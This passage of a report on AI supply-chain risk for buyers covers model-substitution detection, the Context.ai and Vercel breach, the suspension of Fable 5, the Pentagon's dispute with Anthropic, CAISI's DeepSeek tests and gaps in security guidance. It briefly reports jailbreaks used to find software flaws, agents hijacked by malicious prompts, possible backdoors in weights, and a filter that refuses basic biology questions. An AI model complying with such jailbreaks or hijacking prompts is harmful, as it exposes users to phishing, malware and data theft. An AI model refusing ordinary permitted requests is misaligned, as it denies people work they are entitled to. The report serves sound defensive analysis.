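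A provider can make substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that tests that use only the text of answers are poor at detecting both this tactic and quantization. If a share *q* of the answers comes from another model, the measured difference (MMD²) is multiplied by *q*². With a fifth of requests diverted, the difference falls to 4% of what it would be under full substitution, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it.

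Tests for changes to a hosted model are much more sensitive if the API reveals the probability the model assigned to each word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used these probabilities in hourly checks, and its method could detect a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier tests. But many providers don't reveal these probabilities, and nobody can calculate what share of the 37 suspected changes were false alarms.

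All these tests can flag differences that don't matter to the customer. Facchini's experiment with startup pitches instead measured particular behaviours directly. A buyer can do the same with its own task, although a small sample can miss a real decline. Suppose the insurer checks 200 summaries in January and another 200 in June, and the true share of correct summaries has fallen from 95% to 90%, doubling the error rate. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would detect the decline only about half the time.

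### AI features and tools that nobody reviewed

AI can enter an organisation without anyone buying it. A company that supplies email or case-management software adds a "summarise" button in a routine update, and text that used to stay with that company now also goes to a model provider. The customer may have assessed the software years earlier, before the button existed, and an update does not in itself require a new assessment.

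The terms behind the button can then change again. Suppose the supplier uses an older Claude model with zero retention and wants to upgrade to Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's instructions, it must first turn on data storage in its account settings unless it has one of the special arrangements. The supplier therefore knows about the change, but its customers see the same button as before. Anthropic also lets certain products built on Claude offer zero retention to their own eligible business customers, so two programs that use the same model may treat the same document differently.

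Suppliers have some reason to be careful about giving new vendors access to data. Companies that Anthropic consulted complained that each time they do so, they have to notify all their customers and update contracts. That notice may be a customer's only warning that a familiar program has started sending text somewhere new, and it is easy to delete unread.

Employees also sign up for AI tools on their own. In June 2025 Context.ai, a small company, released an "AI Office Suite" for consumers, with agents that could act in a user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. In March 2026 an attacker broke into Context.ai's cloud environment and probably stole users' access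 tokens.

Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. These held settings that customers had stored for their applications, which can include API keys and database passwords. The attacker could read any settings that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Vercel contacted a limited group of customers and told them to replace their credentials. It did not close the incident until 16 October, six months after announcing it.

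Vercel traces the incident to the break-in at Context.ai, while Context.ai notes that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to a company account. Both explanations are plausible, but Vercel could have fixed only the second problem in advance. Administrators can usually require approval before an outside application connects to company accounts. Neither company has said whether Vercel had approved the tool, so it is unclear whether its use was unauthorised, though the attack would have worked either way.

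A rule against unapproved tools would help more with the other danger, employees pasting confidential text into personal accounts. Pasting uses no token, so the administrator has nothing to block, and the consumer terms in the table apply. Offering an approved tool about as good as the personal one would probably prevent more of this than the rule.

### JPMorgan's objection to hosted software

Four months before the Drift thefts, the security chief of JPMorgan Chase described a very similar attack in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). Opet's hypothetical example was an AI service that optimises calendars and connects to a company's email with an access token and "read only" rights. An attacker who broke into the service could read the company's confidential mail. Opet argued that such connections bypass the barriers companies had spent decades putting between the internet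 and their internal systems.

Opet's second complaint was about concentration. Suppliers often sell software only as a hosted service, and a few large ones serve much of the economy, so a breach or outage at one of them can affect all its customers at once. Opet blamed competition for making suppliers put new features ahead of security, and asked for continuous evidence that their controls work instead of annual compliance checks. JPMorgan's suppliers had suffered several incidents in the previous three years, and the bank had cut off some of those suppliers. Opet urged other customers to "reject these integration models without better solutions".

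A common argument for hosted services is that a large provider often runs systems more securely than its customers could. The LiteLLM case offers some support for this, because customers of its hosted service escaped the March malware. A provider can also fix a known flaw for everyone in an afternoon, while teams that run the software themselves may stay on the old version for months. In the Drift case, the attacker got in with tokens stolen from a much smaller company, not by breaking into Salesforce's platform.

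Both sides can be right, because one is counting the risk to each company and the other the risk of many companies being breached at once. Suppose 700 companies would each have a 2% chance of a breach every year if they ran their own software, and a shared provider has a 0.5% chance. Moving to the provider cuts each company's risk by three quarters, and the average number of companies breached per year falls from 14 to 3.5. But the 14 breaches would happen separately, whereas a breach of the provider, expected about once in 200 years, would hit all 700 companies on the same day. An insurer should probably accept that trade-off. A bank regulator might not, and JPMorgan has reasons to think like a regulator, since it has far more security staff than most companies and depends on other banks staying open.

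The reply also holds only for large, well-run providers. Salesloft failed to notice an intruder for months, and Context.ai was a small company that held keys to its users' work accounts. TechRadar's *From Risk to Resilience*, the hosted-software side's response to the letter, concedes that criminals are shifting their attacks to vendors because big businesses have invested so heavily in their own security.

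Opet mentioned some compromises, such as letting customers run the service in their own cloud accounts. The storage arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 partly do this, since the customer can hold the stored text and the encryption keys, but the provider still runs the model. These arrangements would not have helped Drift's customers, because their data was already in accounts they controlled and the attacker had a valid token to read it.

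## What happens when a vendor is barred or withdraws its model?

A customer can lose access to a hosted model without any attack, which is called continuity risk. The provider may retire the model, go bankrupt, suffer an outage or receive an order from a government. Providers usually announce a retirement in advance and offer a newer model. Outages happen without notice but normally end within hours. A bankrupt vendor's service may continue for months or stop as soon as the vendor misses a payment to its cloud provider, and there may be nobody left to return the customer's data. Government orders against a model were almost unknown until 2026, when Anthropic was the target of two.

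In the insurer's case, any of these could happen to the model provider, with which the insurer has no contract. The insurer would learn of the problem from its vendor, or by noticing that a summary had not arrived.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received an export control order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and the US had never before enforced them to control access to an AI model, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The order covered all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic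 switched both models off for everyone that day, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Customers had no notice of the government's action, which it took after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

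Customers could keep working because Anthropic's other models stayed available and programs could switch back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, so few customers can have built much that depended on it. The same order six months later would have done far more damage. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but foreign partners had to keep waiting. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, though customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer.

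When the service returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the filter also stops more harmless coding requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of weaker results and of refusals to answer basic biology questions. Anyone who had tested the model in its first three days therefore needed to test it again.

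Similar interruptions seem likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government preview before their wider release in July. The rules for such reviews were still secret in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so customers can't work out which model might be interrupted next. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A vendor that could show which of its users were American might have kept some of them connected in June, if Anthropic had been able to rely on that information.

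### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic took longer to affect customers. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

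On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use an emergency law to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since the label implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and forcing Anthropic to supply it implies that the government needs it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company was formally designated a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

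The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records how customers rushed to respond. The health department told its staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an organisation would rather do before it loses a supplier. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week. One of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the label meant for them. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its own systems.

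Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the label did not meet the requirements of the procurement law at issue in that case.

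The other case concerned a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to MeriTalk, the designation bars contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, and the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused in April to suspend it. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

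The ban can affect more work than it formally covers. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. For a company whose military and civilian teams share the same software, that may be easier than proving that Claude was never used on a defence contract.

### Is a vendor's influence over its model a security risk?

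The Pentagon argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had pointed to the model's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in its vendor. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them calling Claude "a fundamental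 black box".

Evidence in the California case undercut part of the memo. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that after handing over the model it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Each new version is an entirely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. By August the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic.

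The concerns in the memo apply much more to an ordinary API customer than to the Pentagon, because Anthropic can change or switch off a model that runs on its own service, as it did in June.

A narrower version of the argument is still consistent with this evidence. Anthropic trains every new version of its model, and testing can't rule out hidden behaviour in the weights, so a buyer that distrusts the company has a reason to worry about the next one. But this is equally true of OpenAI, Google or any other developer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government on different grounds, arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. That is a sensible reason not to buy Claude, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors, but it is a weaker reason to stop contractors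 from using Claude to write ordinary software.

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association, also objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk. If the decision stands, contractors will have to consider whether each of their AI vendors might get into a dispute with the government.

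### Chinese models

Governments have worried about Chinese models for longer. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI compared them with four American models, including GPT-5 and Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost and security.

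Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those on American models to follow malicious prompts. In simulations, these prompts led agents to send phishing emails, run malware or steal data. When testers used jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models (both figures are from BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*).

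The first result matters more for the claims tool, because strangers write the claim documents while only the insurer's staff type requests. Still, a hijacker can do much less with a program that can only write summaries than with an agent that can send email.

CAISI isn't a neutral party, since it ran the tests under a government plan that also aims to keep American AI in the lead. Independent replication would be welcome, but the gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for small choices in test design to explain. The cost comparison is easier to dispute. CAISI found one American model 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best at similar performance, but the result depends on the models chosen, and someone who runs the weights on their own machines pays for hardware instead.

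Those models are now old. CAISI has since tested DeepSeek V4 and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. NIST reports that V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, against 81% for GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, where the scores were 44% and 78%. GPT-5.4 mini dropped by about as much as V4 between the two tests, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from middling ones, though V4 may also have seen the public problems in training. None of these scores measures resistance to hijacking or rules out a backdoor.

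A buyer also needs to know where the model runs, because that determines who receives the text. Someone who uses DeepSeek's own app or API sends their text to a Chinese company. Under its privacy policy in early 2025, DeepSeek stored users' data on servers in China, within reach of Chinese authorities. Someone who downloads the open weights and runs them on their own machines sends DeepSeek nothing. If an American cloud company runs the weights, that company receives the text instead. Running the model outside DeepSeek's service doesn't remove the weaknesses CAISI found, because those come with the weights.

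Many official bans don't clearly distinguish between a vendor's app and its model weights. In early 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems, Texas banned them from state-owned devices, and Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Such rules change often and mostly bind public bodies or DeepSeek itself. A private insurer is usually free to use the weights, but one with government customers should check the current rules and whether they cover the weights as well as the app.

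Customers outside the United States now have similar questions about American models. An industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to them after the June order (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Open weights from any country have an advantage here. Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so nobody can switch off a copy a customer already has, although a government can still forbid its use.

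### What a fallback costs

The best fallback depends on what goes wrong. An older model from the same provider was enough in June but didn't help in March.

| What happens | Older model, same provider | Second provider | Open-weight model on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order against one model | Works | Works | Works |
| Government bans the provider | Fails | Works | Works, unless the ban covers its developer |
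| Provider has an outage or goes bankrupt | Usually fails | Works, unless both use the same cloud host | Works |
| Provider retires the model | Works until that model retires too | Works | Works |

Even with an AI gateway, someone has to rewrite the instructions for the new model and test it when switching providers. Programmers write instructions by trial and error with one model, and another may respond to them differently. The new model might leave out policy exclusions that the old one always listed, put dates in a format the next program can't read, or refuse to summarise an injury report.

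Testing is probably the larger cost. The vendor needs to check about 435 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that the fallback makes errors in 10% of summaries when the main model makes them in 5%, using the previous section's significance test. At ten minutes per summary, a claims handler would need 145 hours to check all 870, and the vendor would have to repeat some of the checks for each new version of either model. Having both models summarise the same claims saves time, but the vendor still needs several hundred checks.

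A self-hosted model needs hardware as well. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, which fits on two 80 GB processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each processor, keeping the model ready all year costs about $53,000. The vendor could instead store the weights and rent processors only in an emergency. This costs almost nothing until then, but if a major provider fails, many other companies will want those processors at the same time.

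A fallback that nobody uses can also stop working without anyone noticing. The vendor could routinely send one claim in fifty through it, which would reveal most faults early. But if the fallback is a second provider, another company would receive doctors' letters every day, not just in an emergency.

The insurer's cheapest fallback may be its own claims handlers. If it has kept enough of them, they can read a sixty-page claim without a model, though more slowly.

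## How well does current guidance cover these risks, and what explains the gaps?

AI security guidance largely neglected suppliers in early 2025. The main documents now all mention supplier risk, but few help a buyer decide that a particular product isn't good enough.

Almost all of this guidance is voluntary. Security staff use it to write company policies, vendor questionnaires and contract clauses, so besides naming the risks, it should set requirements that a product could fail and indicate what evidence is enough to show that a product passes. "Assess your vendors thoroughly" is too vague to use this way because it gives no criteria for passing or failing a vendor. Guidance should also cover AI features in software the organisation already has and changes a supplier makes after the sale, because an assessment before purchase misses both.

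### The SANS guidelines

The SANS Institute, a US company that trains security staff, published draft AI guidelines in April 2025. Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Draft: Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.1*, divided the subject into six categories, and none of them was the supply chain. Parts of the matter did appear elsewhere. Advice on hosted models and on models from Hugging Face came under "Deployment Strategies", and bills of materials came under governance. (A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, called an SBOM for software and an AIBOM for an AI system.)

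The December version, *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), has eight categories. One of them, "AI Supply Chain Management", has four entries and runs to about 450 words.

The entry on hosting compares local and hosted models and advises readers to put their legal requirements in the contract. Its two example questions are whether the provider will keep customers' data or train on it and, if the provider claims to store nothing, what it has done to prevent logging. The draft also included questions about who controls the logs, how long the provider keeps them and who can read them. Version 1.3 omits these questions, although they were probably the most useful part for a buyer like the insurer.

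The entry on public models warns that a download may contain malicious code or a backdoor. It advises readers to test every imported model by hand, as an attacker would, and to keep approved models in an internal store. Keeping a store is good advice, but the entry gives no method, duration or pass mark for the testing, so a team could comply by testing for an afternoon or a month. Even a month of testing would not rule out a backdoor whose trigger the team doesn't know.

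A third entry takes up about a fifth of the category and covers the danger of sharing one's own model, which is not a supplier risk. The last entry recommends creating and maintaining an AIBOM but limiting who sees it, because the details would help an attacker. This is reasonable advice for a vendor, but it also gives the vendor an argument for refusing when a customer asks for the AIBOM.

The category has no entry for software libraries, so someone who followed all of it could still have installed both malicious releases of LiteLLM. Other parts of the guidelines help a little, such as the advice to watch for sudden changes in a model's behaviour, which may indicate an unauthorised update. The text is short partly by design, since it links to longer pages on the same subjects by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance.

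### Longer guidance from Australia and from industry

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, devotes all twelve pages of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) to the supply chain, covering data, models, software, hardware and third-party services. The guidance is the clearest of these documents on AI inside existing products. It advises organisations to find out about AI features "added to existing systems" and decide whether those systems now need different security measures. This would apply to a "summarise" button added in a routine update.

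The guidance also suggests contract terms on limits to training with the customer's data, separate storage locations, audit rights, continuity requirements and a division of responsibilities. The continuity requirements look farsighted, since the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 eight months later.

None of this guidance explains when to reject a vendor or source. The directorate recommends "thorough assessments" of vendors, covering their security practices and track record, but doesn't say what would make a vendor fail. It also recommends models and data from "trusted and reputable" sources without explaining how to recognise them. Most people would have described LiteLLM that way on the morning of 24 March 2026, before its compromise was discovered.

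The part on libraries takes up about half a page. It recommends scanning for malware, checking checksums or signatures, limiting permissions and keeping an SBOM, but it leaves out fixing exact versions and waiting before installing a new release. A signature check would not have stopped the second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, because the project's own pipeline had signed the malicious release.

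Some of the guidance's statistics should also be read with caution. It cites research in which about 25% of organisations reported being victims of data poisoning, but it also explains that poisoning is hard to detect, so some respondents were probably using the term loosely. In March 2026, agencies from eight countries issued guidance under the same title. It repeats at least one weak point of the Australian text, the advice to verify models through reproducible builds.

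The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) is longer and more technical. The coalition is an industry group whose founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the paper's requirements are specific enough for a buyer to ask a vendor, as a yes-or-no question, whether a product meets them. Two examples are prohibiting pickle and similar formats, and pinning all the code used in training to exact versions with verified hashes.

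For hosted models, the coalition lists evidence that a customer should request from the provider:

- cryptographic proof that the running systems match their declared configuration
- reports from vulnerability scans of the components
- access logs
- a signed record of the model's path from development to deployment
- assessments by independent auditors.

This is more specific than anything in the Australian guidance, but the coalition sets no minimum for how many of the five a provider should supply. An ordinary customer of a model API would probably not get the access logs, which may contain information about other customers.

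The coalition also recognises that a provider may change its systems without notice and alter a model in ways that "downstream consumers cannot detect". Its main remedies are documents from the provider and continuous monitoring by the customer. Monitoring won't help much if customers can't detect the change, but the tests of hosted models described earlier suggest that they can detect some changes.

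### NIST, ISO, OWASP and ETSI

NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 and is now revising it. Its Govern 6 section covers policies for risks from third-party software, data and systems, and contingency plans for failures in high-risk ones. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the framework as based on outcomes instead of prescribed methods, with no certification. A companion document from 2024 adds more than 200 suggested actions for generative AI, some about suppliers and their components.

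ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, has 38 controls for managing AI, including some for suppliers, and organisations can be certified as meeting it. Dhiman points out that it governs an organisation's processes rather than specific products. An auditor may confirm that a company has a procedure for choosing suppliers, but the company may still choose a bad one.

NIST has two more specialised documents. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework (CSF 2.0) to AI. SP 800-218A extends NIST's advice on secure software development to AI models. Its intended readers include buyers, but most of its practices are for producers to carry out. OWASP ranks supply chain third in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, and fourth in its list for AI agents. These lists are useful for raising the subject with colleagues, but they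 describe risks and countermeasures rather than conditions of purchase.

EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, is firmer because its provisions use "shall", which marks a requirement in a standard. An organisation that uses a poorly documented model or component must be able to justify that choice in writing, and must tell users before it updates a model. The insurer could hold a vendor to both requirements. However, the lack of another supplier can count as a justification, so a poorly documented component can stay in the product if the organisation records that reason.

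The table compares the three documents that have a section dedicated to the supply chain with the two broad frameworks. It lists components separately from vendors and hosted services where the answers differ.

| Question | SANS v1.3 | Australian Signals Directorate | Coalition for Secure AI | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the risk from open-source components named? | Models, but not libraries | Yes | Yes | Yes, briefly | Only through general controls |
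| Is the risk from vendors and hosted services named? | Mainly hosted models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could a component fail a requirement? | No pass mark for tests | Safe file formats, "where possible" | Yes: pickle, unpinned code | No | No |
| Could a vendor or hosted service fail one? | No, only questions to ask | No, only suggested contract terms | No, only evidence to request | No | No, it applies to the organisation |
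| Is there a standard for enough evidence? | No | No | Kinds of evidence, no minimum | No | For certifying an organisation, not a product |
| Is AI inside bought software covered? | Mentioned without a check | Yes | Leaders should look for it | Not singled out | Not singled out |
| Are changes after purchase covered? | Watch for sudden changes | Retest models, monitor vendors | Monitor the provider | Monitor third-party parts | Yearly audits of the organisation |

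The five documents give their best guidance on components, where a reader can inspect a file or a version number. None of them states a condition under which a buyer must reject a hosted service.

### Evidence that supply chains are covered well

One study found that some frameworks do cover supply chain risks. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, rated five frameworks "Full", "Partial" or "None" on each of ten causes of security failure when governments adopt AI. "Full" meant explicit operational controls or clear accountability. On supply chain exposure, CSF 2.0 and ISO 27001, the main international standard for information security, both received "Full". The AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and COBIT, a framework for managing IT, received "Partial".

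Supply chain exposure is one of the best-covered problems in the comparison. Only six of the 50 ratings are "Full", and it has two of them. Employees' use of unapproved AI tools is rated "None" for all five frameworks.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and the paper contains at least one slip. It credits the AI RMF with an "Explain function", although the paper's own list of the framework's four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) doesn't include one. More importantly, the researchers qualify the "Full" ratings. They write that ISO 27001's supplier controls and NIST's guide to supply chain risk "were designed for software acquisition", not for a live model that customers reach through an API, and that this leaves gaps. A "Full" rating therefore means that a framework has supplier controls, which may not suit a hosted model.

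With that reservation, the comparison is good evidence against the broad complaint. An organisation that already applies ISO 27001 to its suppliers has a process for most of what can go wrong with an ordinary vendor. The AI-specific documents offer less guidance, so a reader who relies on them alone will underestimate how much advice exists.

In June 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI took a less favourable view of other AI frameworks. It reviewed Google's Secure AI Framework, Microsoft's classification of AI security bugs and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the research organisation MITRE. It concluded that all three concentrate on threats to models already in use and give too little coverage to where models come from. This conclusion is consistent with the SANS draft of the same spring, but the coalition gives little evidence for it. The published paper still has an unfilled placeholder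 where it should refer readers to more material on the frameworks.

### Is the gap in coverage, detail or use?

One way to find out is to look for advice that would have limited the damage in the incidents described earlier.

| Incident | Advice that would have helped | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM releases | Pin libraries to exact versions with hashes | Coalition for Secure AI |
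| Mir2k's changed chat template | Keep approved models in an internal store | SANS |
| Stolen Drift tokens | Give each tool the least access it needs | All three supply chain documents, in general terms |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | Agree continuity terms or prepare a fallback | Australian Signals Directorate, Coalition for Secure AI, NIST AI RMF |
| Vercel employee's use of Context.ai | Direct staff to approved AI tools | SANS |
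| New retention rules for Fable 5 | Ask how long the provider keeps its logs | The SANS draft, but not version 1.3 |

For every incident, at least one document gives relevant advice, so coverage is no longer the main problem. But no single document has all six pieces of advice, and several are only a line or two among hundreds. They are also easier to find in hindsight. A security officer who read "least privilege" in 2025 would have had to work out alone that it applied to a chatbot on the company website and to the old support cases the chatbot could read.

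Guidance is least detailed for hosted services. A programmer can follow an instruction to use "exact versions with hashes" the same day, but "continuous monitoring" of a provider could mean reading its announcements, asking it for a yearly report or running hundreds of test prompts every night, and these differ enormously in cost.

Many organisations also don't use the advice they have. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. The survey is older than most of the documents compared here, so the share with such a process may have risen since. But longer guidance wouldn't help an organisation that doesn't check AI tools at all.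 Most of the packages that depended on LiteLLM in March 2026 didn't follow the advice to pin libraries, which is much older than LiteLLM.

The conference paper *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), unrelated to the Plexal and Oxford report of that name, provides evidence on what developers struggle with. The three researchers, who followed the flagged sentiment model described earlier, collected discussions from Hugging Face and related projects on GitHub. They trained a classifier to find the ones about security, which produced 312,868 posts from more than 4,600 projects. They then read a sample of 753 and recorded each problem and proposed solution. The last column below divides the number of solutions by the number of problems.

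| Area | Problems recorded | Solutions recorded | Solutions per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own software and systems | 945 | 369 | 39 |
| Outside libraries, services and tools | 339 | 289 | 85 |
| Models | 164 | 33 | 20 |
| Data | 77 | 6 | 8 |

Developers seem to know how to deal with outside libraries, by upgrading them, replacing them, or checking their hashes and signatures. For models and data, they mostly had workarounds, such as rewording a prompt. The ratios are only a rough guide, because a solution in one area often fixed a problem in another. The researchers also defined security broadly. The most frequent problem they counted, with 325 mentions, was software that crashed or became unstable because its parts were incompatible, which many people would call an ordinary bug. Excluding those cases raises the figure for the project's own software from 39 to about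 60.

The study also shows why some official advice goes unused. OWASP recommends vetting models and data before use, but Nguyen and colleagues found that developers often can't do this properly because they can't see inside the model or the data. The sample is people who build AI projects in public, so it offers little evidence about companies that only buy AI. Still, some of the problems developers complained of would be familiar to those companies, such as outages at outside services that stopped the developers' applications, and packages that sent users' documents to a web service without disclosing it.

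The main problem with guidance on libraries is that too few organizations follow it, while the main problem with guidance on hosted services is that it lacks detail. For the contents of models, guidance can't offer a complete solution because nobody has one.

### Why the gaps exist

AI guidance often leaves ordinary supplier security to other documents. The Australian Signals Directorate says its AI guidance covers only what is specific to AI and refers readers to its general supply chain publication. NIST's Cyber AI Profile similarly builds on CSF 2.0. Some government buyers would approve of this division. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day discussion in July 2025 among 12 people from six US government agencies. Participants argued that systems built on language models are still software, and that anyone who analyses them only as AI is "missing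 the bulk of the problem".

They have a point about libraries, because the attackers who reached LiteLLM in March could have done the same to any popular Python package, and the defences would have been identical. The AI documents cover libraries so briefly because they rely on general guidance, and this does little harm if people read both. But that reliance doesn't justify how little the AI documents say about hosted models, because the general guidance doesn't deal with a product whose maker can change its behaviour overnight.

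Much of the guidance also suits people who build AI better than people who buy it. The Australian guidance lists ten protective measures for models, including adversarial training, pruning weights and combining several models. A customer of a hosted service could carry out perhaps two of them, choosing a trusted supplier and testing the results. Authorship may partly explain this, because people tend to write down the controls they know how to operate. Most of the 24 contributors to SANS version 1.3 work for security or software companies, and few appear to come from organisations that mainly buy AI. But the Australian guidance and the Coalition for Secure AI both address buyers directly in places and still set no threshold for a hosted service, so there must be other reasons too.

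One explanation for the gaps is that nobody has agreed what to measure. Participants at the summit reported by Hamer and colleagues said there was no good way to measure the harm from insecure software, and they didn't know what success would look like for supply chain security as a whole. They also couldn't say what an SBOM for AI should contain at a minimum, because every producer was doing it differently. This explanation is convincing for model weights, since no number of tests would prove that a model has no backdoor.

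But many useful requirements don't depend on unsolved science, because it is clear whether a vendor has met them. A document could require vendors to set a deadline for deleting customers' text, name every company that receives it, or announce model changes a fixed number of days ahead. Choosing 30 days over 60 would be somewhat arbitrary, but standards bodies often choose arbitrary numbers. The lack of agreed measures therefore explains less of the gap in guidance on hosted services than it seems to.

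Lack of access probably explains more. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that contracts limit what customers can see of a managed service and that some providers are more open than others. US government agencies also have trouble getting this information. One participant at the summit described vendors who avoided requests for SBOMs by saying they couldn't produce one, handing over a partial list, or admitting to open-source components without naming them. The vendors argued that without a direct government requirement, an agency couldn't force them to supply a full SBOM. Other participants were "horrified". One had found that an agency's size helped in negotiations, but not every agency is big, and sometimes no other vendor sells what an agency needs.

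An insurer with a few thousand employees has far less leverage over vendors than a US agency, let alone JPMorgan. This may help explain why guidance uses "request" instead of "require". If a document told small buyers to reject every vendor that withheld its component list, they might have nobody left to buy from, and would ignore the document. But if every document only suggests that customers ask, a vendor loses little by refusing.

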